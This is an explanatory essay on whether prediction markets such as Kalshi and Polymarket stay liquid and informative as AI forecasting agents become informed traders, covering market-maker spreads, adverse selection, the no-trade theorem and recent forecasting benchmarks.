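# Can information markets survive when most informed traders are AI agents?

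## How an information market turns bets into prices, and who bears the losses

An information market is a market whose prices are useful to people who do not trade in it. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026), Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, uses the phrase for prediction markets, where people bet on elections, wars or interest rates, and describes the bettors as the suppliers of the information. Stock exchanges fit the definition too, since a lender or a journalist can read a company's share price without owning a share. The asset manager Franklin Templeton uses prediction markets this way. It takes no positions on events but feeds prediction-market data into its investment views (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*).

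Information markets work because somebody is willing to trade with people who may know more. Better-informed traders expect to profit, and their profit is somebody else's loss. Until recently, the well-informed traders were people, who sleep, want payment for their time and can follow only so many questions, or programs that people had written for one narrow task. An AI agent is software built on a general model, usually a language model, that researches, decides and trades without a person approving each step. It does not tire, and one owner can run thousands of copies. If agents like these become most of the informed traders, two questions arise that may have different answers: whether the people trading against them can still make money, and whether prices stay informative.

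### One contract, from offer to settlement

The simplest contract is a binary contract, which pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi and Polymarket are the two main exchanges for these contracts. Kalshi uses an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and quantity.

In a market on whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, the best standing offer to buy a contract might be 48 cents and the best offer to sell 52 cents. The midpoint, 50 cents, implies a probability of roughly 50%. The traders who post these offers are called market makers, or makers. According to *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), Kalshi attributes only about 5% of matched bids to big institutions and the rest to more than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals.

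A taker now accepts the offer at 52 cents and buys one contract, paying 2 cents more than the midpoint to trade immediately. Those 2 cents are the half-spread, which the maker earns on the trade if prices do not move.

Both sides put up cash when they trade. The taker deposits 52 cents and the maker deposits the other 48, because selling "yes" at 52 amounts to buying "no" at 48. The exchange holds the dollar until the meeting and then gives it to the winner. If the bank cuts rates, the taker gains 48 cents and the maker loses 48. If it does not, the taker loses 52 and the maker gains 52. If the true probability of a cut is 50%, the maker gains 2 cents on average (half of 52 minus half of 48), which is half the spread. If another taker had sold "yes" at 48 before the meeting, the maker would have bought at 48, sold at 52 and kept 4 cents whatever the bank did.

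Now suppose the taker has worked out that the chance of a cut is really 70%. The trade looks the same to the maker, but on average the taker now gains 70 minus 52, or 18 cents, and the maker loses 18 cents. Economists call this loss adverse selection because makers trade most with informed takers when the makers' offers are wrong.

That taker also has a reason to keep buying until no offers below 70 cents remain. Each purchase uses up the cheapest offers in the book, and makers who see steady buying raise their own prices. The midpoint climbs towards 70, and anyone can see it, even without an account. The makers who sold at 52, 55 and 60 on the way up have paid for that public information by selling too low.

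### Where the winnings come from

On every binary contract, one side's gain is the other's loss, so trading is zero-sum before fees, and traders as a group lose money after them. The venture investor a16z put the fees at $647 million for October 2026 alone, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Shares differ because a growing company can enrich all its shareholders together, but a trader who buys just before good news still gains what the seller would have made by holding.

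So informed traders can profit only at the expense of makers or of uninformed takers, meaning people with no better estimate than the current price. The money often passes from the uninformed to the informed through the makers. Bartlett and O'Hara describe a Kalshi contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026. Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event. Members of the fraternity bought "no", the price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend.

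Over the life of the contract, takers bought 518,000 "yes" contracts at an average of 19 cents. All of them expired worthless, so makers gained about $98,000 on those trades. Makers finished only $29,274 ahead overall, so the other $69,000 or so must have gone to the takers who bought the remaining 370,000 contracts, on "no". Some of those buyers hadn't heard the fraternity's news, so traders who had heard it made at most that much from it. Still, the enthusiasts who hoped to see Bezos paid for both the informed traders' winnings and the makers' profit. Makers also came out ahead across Bartlett and O'Hara's wider sample, though they aren't guaranteed to.

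Many uninformed traders bet because they mistakenly believe they know something about the outcome. Bartlett and O'Hara borrow an old term for them, "quasi-informed". Other uninformed traders bet for fun.

A hedger, by contrast, may knowingly make a trade that loses money on average, because it works as insurance. Gouker (2026), in *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge*, reproduces the exchange's example of Adam Farr, who runs a property business in the ski town of Big Sky and bought "no" on the resort opening before November 22. A late opening would cost him bookings, but the contract would then offset some of that loss. The example comes from a marketing email, however, and hedgers seem to be scarce so far. Chernikova spoke to a broker who arranges hedges on Kalshi and had about five active trading parties.

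The professionals are mostly on the other side. Institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October 2026, up from $622.7 million in April, and that figure excludes market makers. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College who studies prediction markets, told Chernikova that the institutions fall into three groups: some make markets, some take the other side of parlays (bundled bets that pay only if every result comes in), and some trade against small bettors' habits, such as overpaying for longshots. All three groups need less careful counterparties. According to Gouker's *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (2026), investigators for the New York City Council reported "highly disproportionate net losses" among individual accounts compared with institutional ones. Those findings are preliminary and came from an inquiry into marketing, but their direction is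 what one would expect from the zero-sum accounting.

### Why the informed cannot trade only with each other

Fully rational traders would not bet against one another on the strength of private research alone. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved this no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. It applies to traders who start from the same probabilities (a common prior), dislike risk, and have already shared out their risks as well as trading allows. If some of them then receive private information, that information alone gives them no reason to trade, whatever the rules of the market, because a trader's willingness to take one side of a bet is evidence against the other side.

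The proof also assumes that the trade is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it suits everyone, knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. Milgrom and Stokey give an example that shows how much the proof depends on this assumption. Recast as a bet at 50 cents on a rate cut, the example has five possible situations and two traders, Ann and Ben, who each learn only part of the truth from their research.

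| Situation | How likely it is | Chance of a cut | What Ann can tell | What Ben can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose situation 3 is the true one. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes a cut 67% likely, so "yes" looks cheap to her at 50 cents. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which puts the chance at 33%, so he is willing to buy "no". If they are naive, they trade, each expecting to win.

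A more careful Ann asks when Ben would agree to the bet. He would refuse in situation 1, where he knows that a cut is 80% likely. So if Ann learned "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, she could conclude that it was situation 2, where "yes" is a bad buy. She should therefore refuse whenever she learns "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse whenever he learns "4 or 5", because Ann would never buy "yes" in situation 5 and he would be left betting against a cut in situation 4. In the original trade, Ann has learned "3 or 4". Ben would have refused in 4, so she can conclude from his acceptance that it is situation 3. Ben can work out the same thing. Both then know that the bet is a coin toss at a fair price, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline it.

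Trading therefore requires that one of the theorem's conditions fail. Farr wanted to get rid of a risk, and the Bezos enthusiasts did not ask why someone was so willing to sell to them. No real trader, human or machine, reasons as thoroughly as Ann and Ben, so the theorem describes a limiting case, not a forecast of what agents will do. It does show that better reasoning on all sides removes some of the trades a market depends on.

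### Liquidity without price discovery, and the reverse

Milgrom and Stokey also showed that prices can move to reflect everything traders privately know even if nobody trades. Traders who know that others have received news revise what they would pay, and the price changes to reflect that news. Liquidity, meaning how much people can trade quickly at close to the current price, is therefore separate from price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what traders know.

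A nervous market maker might offer to buy the rate-cut contract at 30 cents and sell it at 70. The 50-cent midpoint could still be exactly right and useful to a newspaper, so price discovery would survive. But the market would have lost its liquidity, because a business that wanted to hedge would have to pay 20 cents above the midpoint and would probably give up.

The opposite failure also happens. Alongside the Bezos contract, Kalshi listed one on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the same game. It opened at about 77 cents and stayed near there until the day of the game, when traders realised he was not coming and the price fell towards zero. Takers could trade easily, and makers earned $1.18 million from them. But for days the price did not reflect the outcome, either because nobody knew it or nobody who knew it traded.

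In Asterisk, the head of FutureSearch, a startup that provides AI forecasters, tested whether busier markets were more accurate, using Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026. Higher volume went with higher accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets, the relationship was not statistically significant.

Headline volumes are an even poorer guide to liquidity or accuracy. By a16z's count, prediction-market trading reached a record $123.6 billion in October 2026, but that is face value, which counts every contract as the full dollar it might pay. Traders paid $22.7 billion. The gap comes largely from very cheap bets. On one Saturday in September, Tupikova reported in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (2026), long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's $3 billion of volume, but traders staked only $4.1 million on them, less than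 half a cent per dollar of face value.

Most of the trading is also on questions that few outsiders need answered. According to figures Chernikova cites, sports contracts and combined bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Radde calculated in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) that trading on the year's US midterm elections totaled $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket over the whole cycle.

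### What AI agents could change

AI agents could change this arrangement in several ways, and the effects need not all go in the same direction. The most obvious way is by changing the informed share, the fraction of takers who have better information than the price reflects. In the rate-cut market, the maker earns an average of 2 cents from each of nine uninformed takers, just enough to cover the 18 cents it loses to a tenth taker who knows that the true chance is 70%. If two of the ten takers are informed, the maker loses money and has to quote a wider spread or stop quoting.

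Makers' losses depend on how much informed traders know as well as how many there are. A taker who puts the chance of a cut at 55% expects to earn only 3 cents by buying at 52, and one who puts it at 51% should not buy at all. The half-spread keeps traders with small advantages out of the market. Many agents whose estimates are each slightly better than the price may therefore cost makers less than a few people with inside information.

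A trader can profit from being fast without having any insight. When the bank announces a cut, anyone who reads the statement before the maker cancels the 52-cent offer can buy a contract for 52 cents that will pay a dollar. Traders call this sniping. Fixed-rule algorithms have long done it with data that arrive in a known format, and a language model can also read a court ruling or a rambling press conference.

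The cost of research also limits informed trading. Kalshi's weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations in 2021 averaged $8,000 of trading each, according to Asterisk, too little to pay for much of an epidemiologist's time. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of these markets implied a 3% chance of a surge in German cases, and the surge came. Kalshi has listed roughly a million standalone markets, and at human wages nobody would study most of them. If an agent can do the work for a few cents, informed trading could reach small markets for the first time. Prices there might improve, but market makers, who have had little to fear from experts, would then routinely face informed traders.

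People who lose to informed traders may change their behaviour too. Someone who asks a chatbot whether Bezos usually goes to the Super Bowl may decide not to pay 19 cents for "yes", leaving less money for other traders to win. But agents may also make betting easier and bring in more people who overpay.

Makers can also use AI agents. A maker whose agent estimates a 70% chance of a cut will not offer to sell at 52, and an agent that watches the news can cancel an old offer before a sniper reaches it. Makers without an agent can only widen their quotes or leave.

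## How much informed trading AI agents do today

An AI agent is an informed trader only if it trades on an estimate that is more accurate than the current price. Plenty of trading software makes no estimate, and a good forecaster costs market makers money only if it trades. There is good evidence that AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The evidence that they profit from these forecasts comes mostly from founders describing their own results, and there is no reliable public count of how many takers are agents.

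### Scoring bots against people

A hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill because it depends on how hard the questions are, so researchers give rival forecasters the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, does this in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Developers enter bots, and ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answer a sample of the bots' questions.

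When the answer to a yes/no question turns out to be yes, the bot team scores 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bots put the chance of a rate cut at 50% and the professionals put it at 60%. If the bank cuts, the bots score about −18. If it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities of no cut, 50% and 40%, and the bots score about +22. An average of zero means the teams did equally well. Overconfidence can lower a score sharply. A team that gave 1% to something that happened would score about −390 against a team that gave it 50%.

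Metaculus picks the ten bots for the team by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot cannot get in through luck on the questions both teams answered. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season with a professional team. The last column of the table converts these scores into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome than the professionals did.

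| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Probability the bots gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | about 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | about 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | about 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | about 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | about 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about 0.3% lower |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which means two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This does not prove that the professionals and the bots are equally good. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, so either side could have been better by a few percent. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won.

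Individual people still do better than individual bots. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The format may have favored the bots slightly, because the professionals had three days for each question, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could read the latest news.

The Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season, involves more luck. In spring 2026, people finished first and second and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded in July that the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot led the table and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but compares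 such standings to exhibition results. By November, Alexander was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the top people on standard questions.

Alexander also cited ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains its index, on which perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose language models without special tuning scored just over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not would score 68.9, so even the best are far from perfect foresight.

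The AI systems are now answering different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that its adjustment for this grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also criticizes the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026), pointing out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise them.

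That criticism of ForecastBench is fair, although the firm making it has an interest in the answer, but it applies much less to FutureEval. The professionals there could see each other's forecasts, comment on them and revise their own, and they answered this year's questions. They still finished only a fraction of a point ahead. Tyler Cowen's guess that AI would match top forecasters in one or two years has held up better than Nate Silver's guess of 10 to 15 years, both of which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger cite in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

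### Beating the price

To make money, an agent has to forecast better than the market price, which already reflects much of what other forecasters think. In July, a system from the startup Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's "market questions", which come from platforms such as Polymarket. But that ranking doesn't compare the system with the price, and a system could do well by copying the price. Good Judgment points to an earlier result in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was shown market prices and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

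The Financial Times tested an AI system against the market on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, with controls to stop the model from recalling the answers. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but did not beat it. Its explanation for one 2026 forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. An agent that copies the market price has no reason to trade, so it doesn't threaten market makers.

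A forecasting system can be less accurate than the market price and still add information that the price does not reflect. The AIA Forecaster, from the hedge fund Bridgewater, was less accurate than the price on heavily traded prediction markets, but a combination of its forecast and the price was more accurate than the price alone, according to Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*.

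Suppose the rate-cut contract again has offers at 48 and 52 cents, and an agent puts the chance of a cut at 70%. An owner who trusts that estimate fully will keep buying up to 70 cents and will probably lose money, because the price is usually closer to the truth. A more careful owner checks past results and might find that the best estimate gives 30% of the weight to the agent and 70% to the price, here the 50-cent midpoint. The combined estimate is 56%, so buying at 52 cents earns 4 cents a contract on average before fees. Kalshi's fee for takers in January 2026 was 7% × price × (1 − price), or about 1.75 cents here, which leaves a little over 2 cents.

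The same forecast can therefore make an agent's owner an informed trader or lose them money to market makers, depending on whether they know how much to trust the agent.

### How much room is left

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an article that Astral Codex Ten quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the error in forecasting comes from irreducible randomness in the events, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy. In chess, by contrast, human limitations leave machines a lot of room to do better.

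The FutureEval scores are consistent with this so far. The bots caught up with the professionals, and the change between spring and summer was not significant. But one season is weak evidence of a plateau.

Daniel Reeves has made a related case. In a 2010 study he co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films' box-office takings. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games unpredictable.

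Skilled forecasters get lower Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) than someone who says 50% to everything. The difference was 0.04 in the sports data and 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, so skill has already removed about three times as much uncertainty on Metaculus as it did in sports. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

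He also estimates how good the best possible AI might be, based on earlier jumps in skill, such as the lead of chess engines over grandmasters. When the market prices a contract at 50 cents and the event goes on to happen, the AI's forecast would average between 54% and 62%. He describes the calculation as napkin math.

An average of four points can hide advantages on individual contracts large enough to worry a market maker with a half-spread of 2 cents. Suppose a forecaster is well calibrated, so that events it calls 64% likely happen 64% of the time. On a batch of contracts priced at 50 cents, it forecasts 64% for half and 36% for the rest. Among the events that happen, its average forecast is 0.64 × 64 plus 0.36 × 36, or about 54%. That is the bottom of Alexander's range, yet the forecaster would make an average of 12 cents per contract, before fees, by buying the first half at 52 cents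 and selling the rest at 48.

So even if Kapoor and Narayanan are nearly right about forecasting, market makers could still lose a lot to agents. Makers would be safe if prices, and not only the best forecasters, were already close to the limit of accuracy.

### What agents have earned

At a prediction-market conference in 2026, the founder of a forecasting startup told Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is a 57,000-fold gain, or almost fivefold every month. Alexander reports this as the founder's own account, and founders who sell forecasts have a reason to tell such stories. People whose bots lost money are also less likely to mention it. The $2 million is small for the industry, since traders on prediction markets paid more than 300 times as much in fees in October 2026 alone.

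When Alexander asked whether the AI could do it again over the next seven months, the founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left. The founder's lead may not last long either. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), good scaffolding, the program that guides a model through its research, is worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models.

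Alexander thinks diligence explains much of the profit. A skilled person may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out what to bet, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An agent can do this in hundreds of markets a week. De Neufville reports that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one tournament question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel.

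This research costs money. FutureSearch, another startup, let Alexander try its forecaster, which spent five minutes on his question, cited 212 sources and used $8 of credits. At a profit of 4 cents a contract, a trader paying that price would need to trade 200 contracts to cover one forecast, and would need to buy another when the news changed. A firm running its own agent presumably pays less, but the smallest markets may still not be worth forecasting.

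Traders can make more money in financial markets. FutureSearch also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander notes that this could be luck. He thinks the best bots may be very slightly better than the best people at finance and very slightly worse elsewhere. One reason is that Preseen's bot beat every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions.

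Sheng and colleagues (2026), cited in Galanis's *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), found that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what a fund's exposure to known risks would explain) 2% to 4% a year higher than other funds. Better-run funds may adopt new tools sooner, which would produce the same gap. A fund can also use a language model to summarise company filings while people make every trade. The finding is therefore better evidence that AI helps professional investors than that agents are replacing them.

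Agents can also lose money. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026, covering Bitcoin, New York's weather and football. Each trading program started with $1,000 per event. An agent running on GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old language model, lost 2.77% overall. A program that traded at random lost 0.13%, and a fixed rule that bet on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.67%.

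Those results are weak evidence about the best agents today. The model saw its cash, its positions and the best quotes, but no news, so it had little basis for thinking any price was wrong. It still traded 2,077 contracts, while the random program traded 83. Makers tend to profit from such uninformed trading. Four events are also too few to rank strategies, and in a replay nobody reacts to the agent's trades.

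### Counting the agents

Many trading bots make no forecast. An arbitrage bot might find "yes" at 45 cents on one exchange and "no" on the same event at 52 cents on another. Buying both costs 97 cents and pays a dollar whatever happens, so the bot profits without predicting the outcome. Sniping bots rely on speed, as did the bots that exploited Polymarket's short-term crypto contracts.

An agent that forecasts does not need to be fast. FutureSearch's five minutes would be far too slow in a race to read the central bank's statement, but would be fine a week before the meeting. Makers defend against sniping by cancelling old offers sooner, but this does not help against a taker who understands the question better than they do.

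Even if exchanges published a count of automated accounts, it would not show how much informed trading AI agents do. Figures for institutional trading don't show this either, because institutions also use people and fixed rules, and individuals can run very good agents. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in the spring FutureEval tournament.

A more promising approach is to look for informed trading directly. Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), whose work Galanis summarises, identified informed traders in real prediction markets from their trading behaviour alone. They found that these traders were a small minority, and that markets with them forecast better than markets without them. The share may differ on an exchange with an order book, because the markets studied used an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. The method also does not distinguish people from AI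 agents.

The number of agents is likely to grow. Robinhood, a large US retail broker, announced in May 2026 that customers can connect AI agents to their accounts to trade automatically. This could increase uninformed trading as much as informed trading. Untuned language models still score slightly below ordinary people on ForecastBench, and a customer who lets one trade freely could lose money to market makers. These models may soon do better, since Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

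### Where agents probably lead already

Agents have little advantage on contracts that depend on private knowledge. Reading every public source would probably not have revealed what Jeff Bezos's stepson had said at a fraternity event. Agents seem to forecast Federal Reserve decisions as well as the market price does, but no better. Most of Kalshi's volume is in sports, where better forecasts may add little if Reeves is right, and much of the advantage in trading during a live game comes from speed.

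Agents can also be badly wrong about fast-changing subjects. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open math questions, by the end of the year, but AI has since solved one. Alexander's sources also believe that superforecasters are still better than AI at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

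AI agents probably already make up most of the informed traders on small contracts about public facts that are tedious to collect, such as official statistics, company figures like Tesla's quarterly deliveries, and elections in countries that few traders follow. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the bots beat the professionals on numerical questions (average score +3.47) but lost on yes/no questions (−2.51), although the samples were small. Exchanges turn numerical questions into sets of binary contracts, as Kalshi does with New York's high temperature. The founder's story also fits, since such easy profits last only while few other traders are doing the research. No one has measured who trades these contracts, but agents will do work that few people would take on for a few hundred dollars, such as reading election results in Amharic.

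## How market makers price the risk of better-informed traders

A market maker quoting a contract on Tesla's quarterly deliveries cannot tell whether the next trader has studied the company or is following a hunch. It therefore has to set prices that don't lose money on average across everyone who might accept them. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) derives those prices for the specialist, the dealer who made the market in each stock on the New York Stock Exchange. The reasoning is simpler for a binary contract.

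### Why a fair price comes with a spread

Suppose takers arrive one at a time and each trades one contract. A share α of them, the informed share, already know the outcome. The rest are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Makers know α and the event's probability p, but they do not know which takers are informed. They have no costs, are indifferent to risk, and compete until they expect to earn nothing on any trade.

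Only a buyer will ever accept an offer to sell. Before posting one, the maker should therefore ask what the contract would be worth if somebody bought it. If the event is going to happen, all the informed takers buy and so do half of the others, which makes the chance that the next taker buys (1 + α)/2. If the event is not going to happen, only uninformed takers buy, and the chance falls to (1 − α)/2. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the price at which the maker breaks even on a sale. The same reasoning gives the price for a purchase:

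- ask = p(1 + α) / (1 + α(2p − 1))
- bid = p(1 − α) / (1 − α(2p − 1))

For a contract worth 50 cents on public information, the gap in dollars between the market maker's buying and selling prices equals α, the share of takers who are informed. If 20% of takers are informed, the maker buys at 40 cents and sells at 60.

The market maker breaks even. Of every ten takers, eight are uninformed and lose 10 cents each on average, or 80 cents in all. The other two know the outcome, so they buy at 60 cents a contract that will pay a dollar, or sell at 40 cents one that will pay nothing. Each makes 40 cents, which also comes to 80 cents.

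Most informed takers are less certain than that. If their estimates are typically d cents away from a 50-cent price, in the right direction, the break-even half-spread is α × d. In the rate-cut market described earlier, one taker in ten was informed and had a 20-cent advantage, so the break-even half-spread was 0.1 × 20 = 2 cents, which is what the makers charged.

A market maker needs a half-spread of 1.6 cents if 40% of takers are agents whose estimates are 4 cents better than the price, and 2.5 cents if 5% are insiders who know the answer. Glosten and Milgrom call their informed traders insiders, but they note that the word could equally cover people who are just very good at processing public information, which fairly describes a forecasting agent.

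The spread on a longshot is small in cents but large relative to the contract's value. If 20% of traders are informed (α = 0.2) and the event has a 5% chance, the market maker bids 3.4 cents and asks 7.3 cents. A buyer therefore pays 46% more than the contract's expected value of 5 cents.

### How the quotes find the truth

In this model, the maker sets its ask at the probability it would assign to the event after selling a contract. After selling at 60 cents, it therefore thinks the event is 60% likely, and it moves its bid to 50 cents and its ask to 69. If the next taker sells at 50, the maker's estimate returns to its original 50%. Each purchase by a taker multiplies the odds (the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen) by (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is 20%. Each sale by a taker divides the odds by the same number, so only the number of purchases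 minus the number of sales affects the maker's estimate.

If the event is going to happen, 60% of takers buy and 40% sell, so the excess of buys over sells grows by one every five trades on average. The maker's estimate rises above 95% when the excess reaches eight, which takes about 40 trades.

| Informed share | Opening quotes (cents) | Excess purchases needed to pass 95% | Trades needed, on average |
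|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 and 55 | 15 | 150 |
| 20% | 40 and 60 | 8 | 40 |
| 40% | 30 and 70 | 4 | 10 |

Doubling the informed share doubles the opening spread and cuts the number of trades needed for the price to approach the answer to about a quarter. Glosten and Milgrom derive the same pattern for small values of α. More informed takers therefore raise costs for a hedger who arrives early, but they give a newspaper that reads the price later in the day a more accurate estimate. A hedger who arrives later also gains, because the spread shrinks as the price approaches the answer. At an estimate of 95%, the spread is about 4 cents. Glosten and Milgrom prove a general version of this result, in which the number of trades multiplied by the square of the average spread has an upper limit that does not depend on how many takers are informed.

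This result is only a limited guide because its proof covers a single piece of private information, which trading gradually reveals. In a live football game, takers can learn something new every minute, so the spread never settles.

The other is that the maker has to know α. A maker who believes that 10% of takers are informed will quote 45 and 55. If the true share is 20%, then out of every ten takers it earns 40 cents from the eight uninformed ones and loses 90 cents to the two informed ones, a loss of 5 cents per contract. Without a reliable count of agents, makers could easily be working with last month's figure. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that a dealer who sees unexpectedly heavy trading should suspect more insiders and widen the spread. Makers can also learn from their losses, but this costs them money every time the share changes.

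### Letting the uninformed leave

This version of the market stays open at any informed share below 100%. If 90% of takers know the answer, the maker breaks even by quoting 5 and 95 cents, because the few uninformed takers still pay 95 cents for a contract that is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing. Raising the ask can only help the maker, since informed buyers gain less and uninformed buyers pay more. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early description of market making in which a wider spread likewise reduces the maker's losses to informed traders and increases its gains from uninformed ones.

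No real hedger behaves like this. Adam Farr, the property manager who bet on a late ski season, might give up a few cents per dollar for insurance, but not 45 cents. Biais, Glosten and Spatt (2004), in *The Microstructure of Stock Markets*, call the assumption "unpalatable" because it doesn't explain why anyone is willing to lose the money, and a model built on it can't be used to judge which market rules are good for these traders.

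The effect of letting them leave is easiest to see in an illustration built on the Glosten-Milgrom model, with numbers that are not from their paper. Suppose each uninformed taker will pay at most some private amount above fair value, and that these limits are spread evenly between 0 and U. At a half-spread of s, the fraction who still trade is 1 − s/U. For a contract worth 50 cents, with everything in dollars, the maker breaks even when

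(1 − α)(1 − s/U)s = α(0.5 − s)

On the left is what the maker earns from the uninformed takers who stay. On the right is what it loses to the informed.

If U is 50 cents, the solution is s = α / (2(1 − α)). With 20% informed traders, the half-spread is 12.5 cents, slightly more than the 10 cents of the original model. With 40% it is 33 cents. At 50% the quotes reach 0 and 100 and trading stops, but observers would see the spread widen before then.

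If U is 20 cents, market makers might not be able to break even. The break-even half-spread is 2.9 cents when 5% of takers are informed, 7.6 cents at 10% and 9.6 cents at 11%. It reaches 11.3 cents when the informed share is 11.3%, and above that share no spread lets the maker break even. At 12%, the maker's best quote is about 11 cents either side of the midpoint, which loses an average of a third of a cent per taker who arrives. A wider quote would increase the loss, because more than half of the uninformed takers have already stopped trading.

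The closing point depends on how the knowledge of the informed (d, which is 50 cents if they are certain) compares with the most that any uninformed taker will pay (U):

| Informed advantage compared with U | Informed share at which the market closes |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 2 times U | 15% |
| 5 times U | 5% |
| 10 times U | 2.6% |

If the informed traders' advantage is smaller than U, the most any uninformed trader would pay to trade, the market never closes. The maker can always set its prices just far enough from its estimate of the value that informed traders can't profit, and earn money from the people with the strongest reasons to trade. For example, agents with a 4-cent advantage cannot close a market in which some hedgers would pay 10 cents to trade.

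This arithmetic is the same whether the informed takers are people or AI agents. It depends on their share, how much they know and how much the uninformed will overpay, and AI agents may change all three. For example, suppose a chatbot starts telling bettors what a contract is worth, and the most that any of them will overpay falls from 20 cents to 10. If the insiders know the outcome for certain, the share of informed takers at which the market closes drops from 11% to 5%. A market with 8% informed takers would then close even if no new informed traders had joined.

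### Markets that close in the published models

Economists have found the same result in several different settings. In Glosten and Milgrom's version, demand from uninformed traders falls as the price rises. When 30% of traders are insiders, and for some starting beliefs, the dealer cannot sell at any price without losing money, although it can still buy. Glosten and Milgrom compare this to Akerlof's lemons problem, in which buyers' fear of bad used cars drives the good ones off the market.

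The closure is also hard to reverse. Trades reveal the insiders' information, so when trading stops, the dealer learns nothing and has no reason to narrow its quotes. The market stays shut until the insiders leave or the news reaches people some other way.

*Insiders, Outsiders, and Market Breakdowns* (Bhattacharya and Spiegel, 1991) models an insider trading with risk-averse outsiders, without a dealer or noise traders. The insider trades both to profit from private information and to hedge. The outsiders will trade with her if hedging is the stronger motive, but refuse if profiting from information is. This result holds for any trading strategy she uses.

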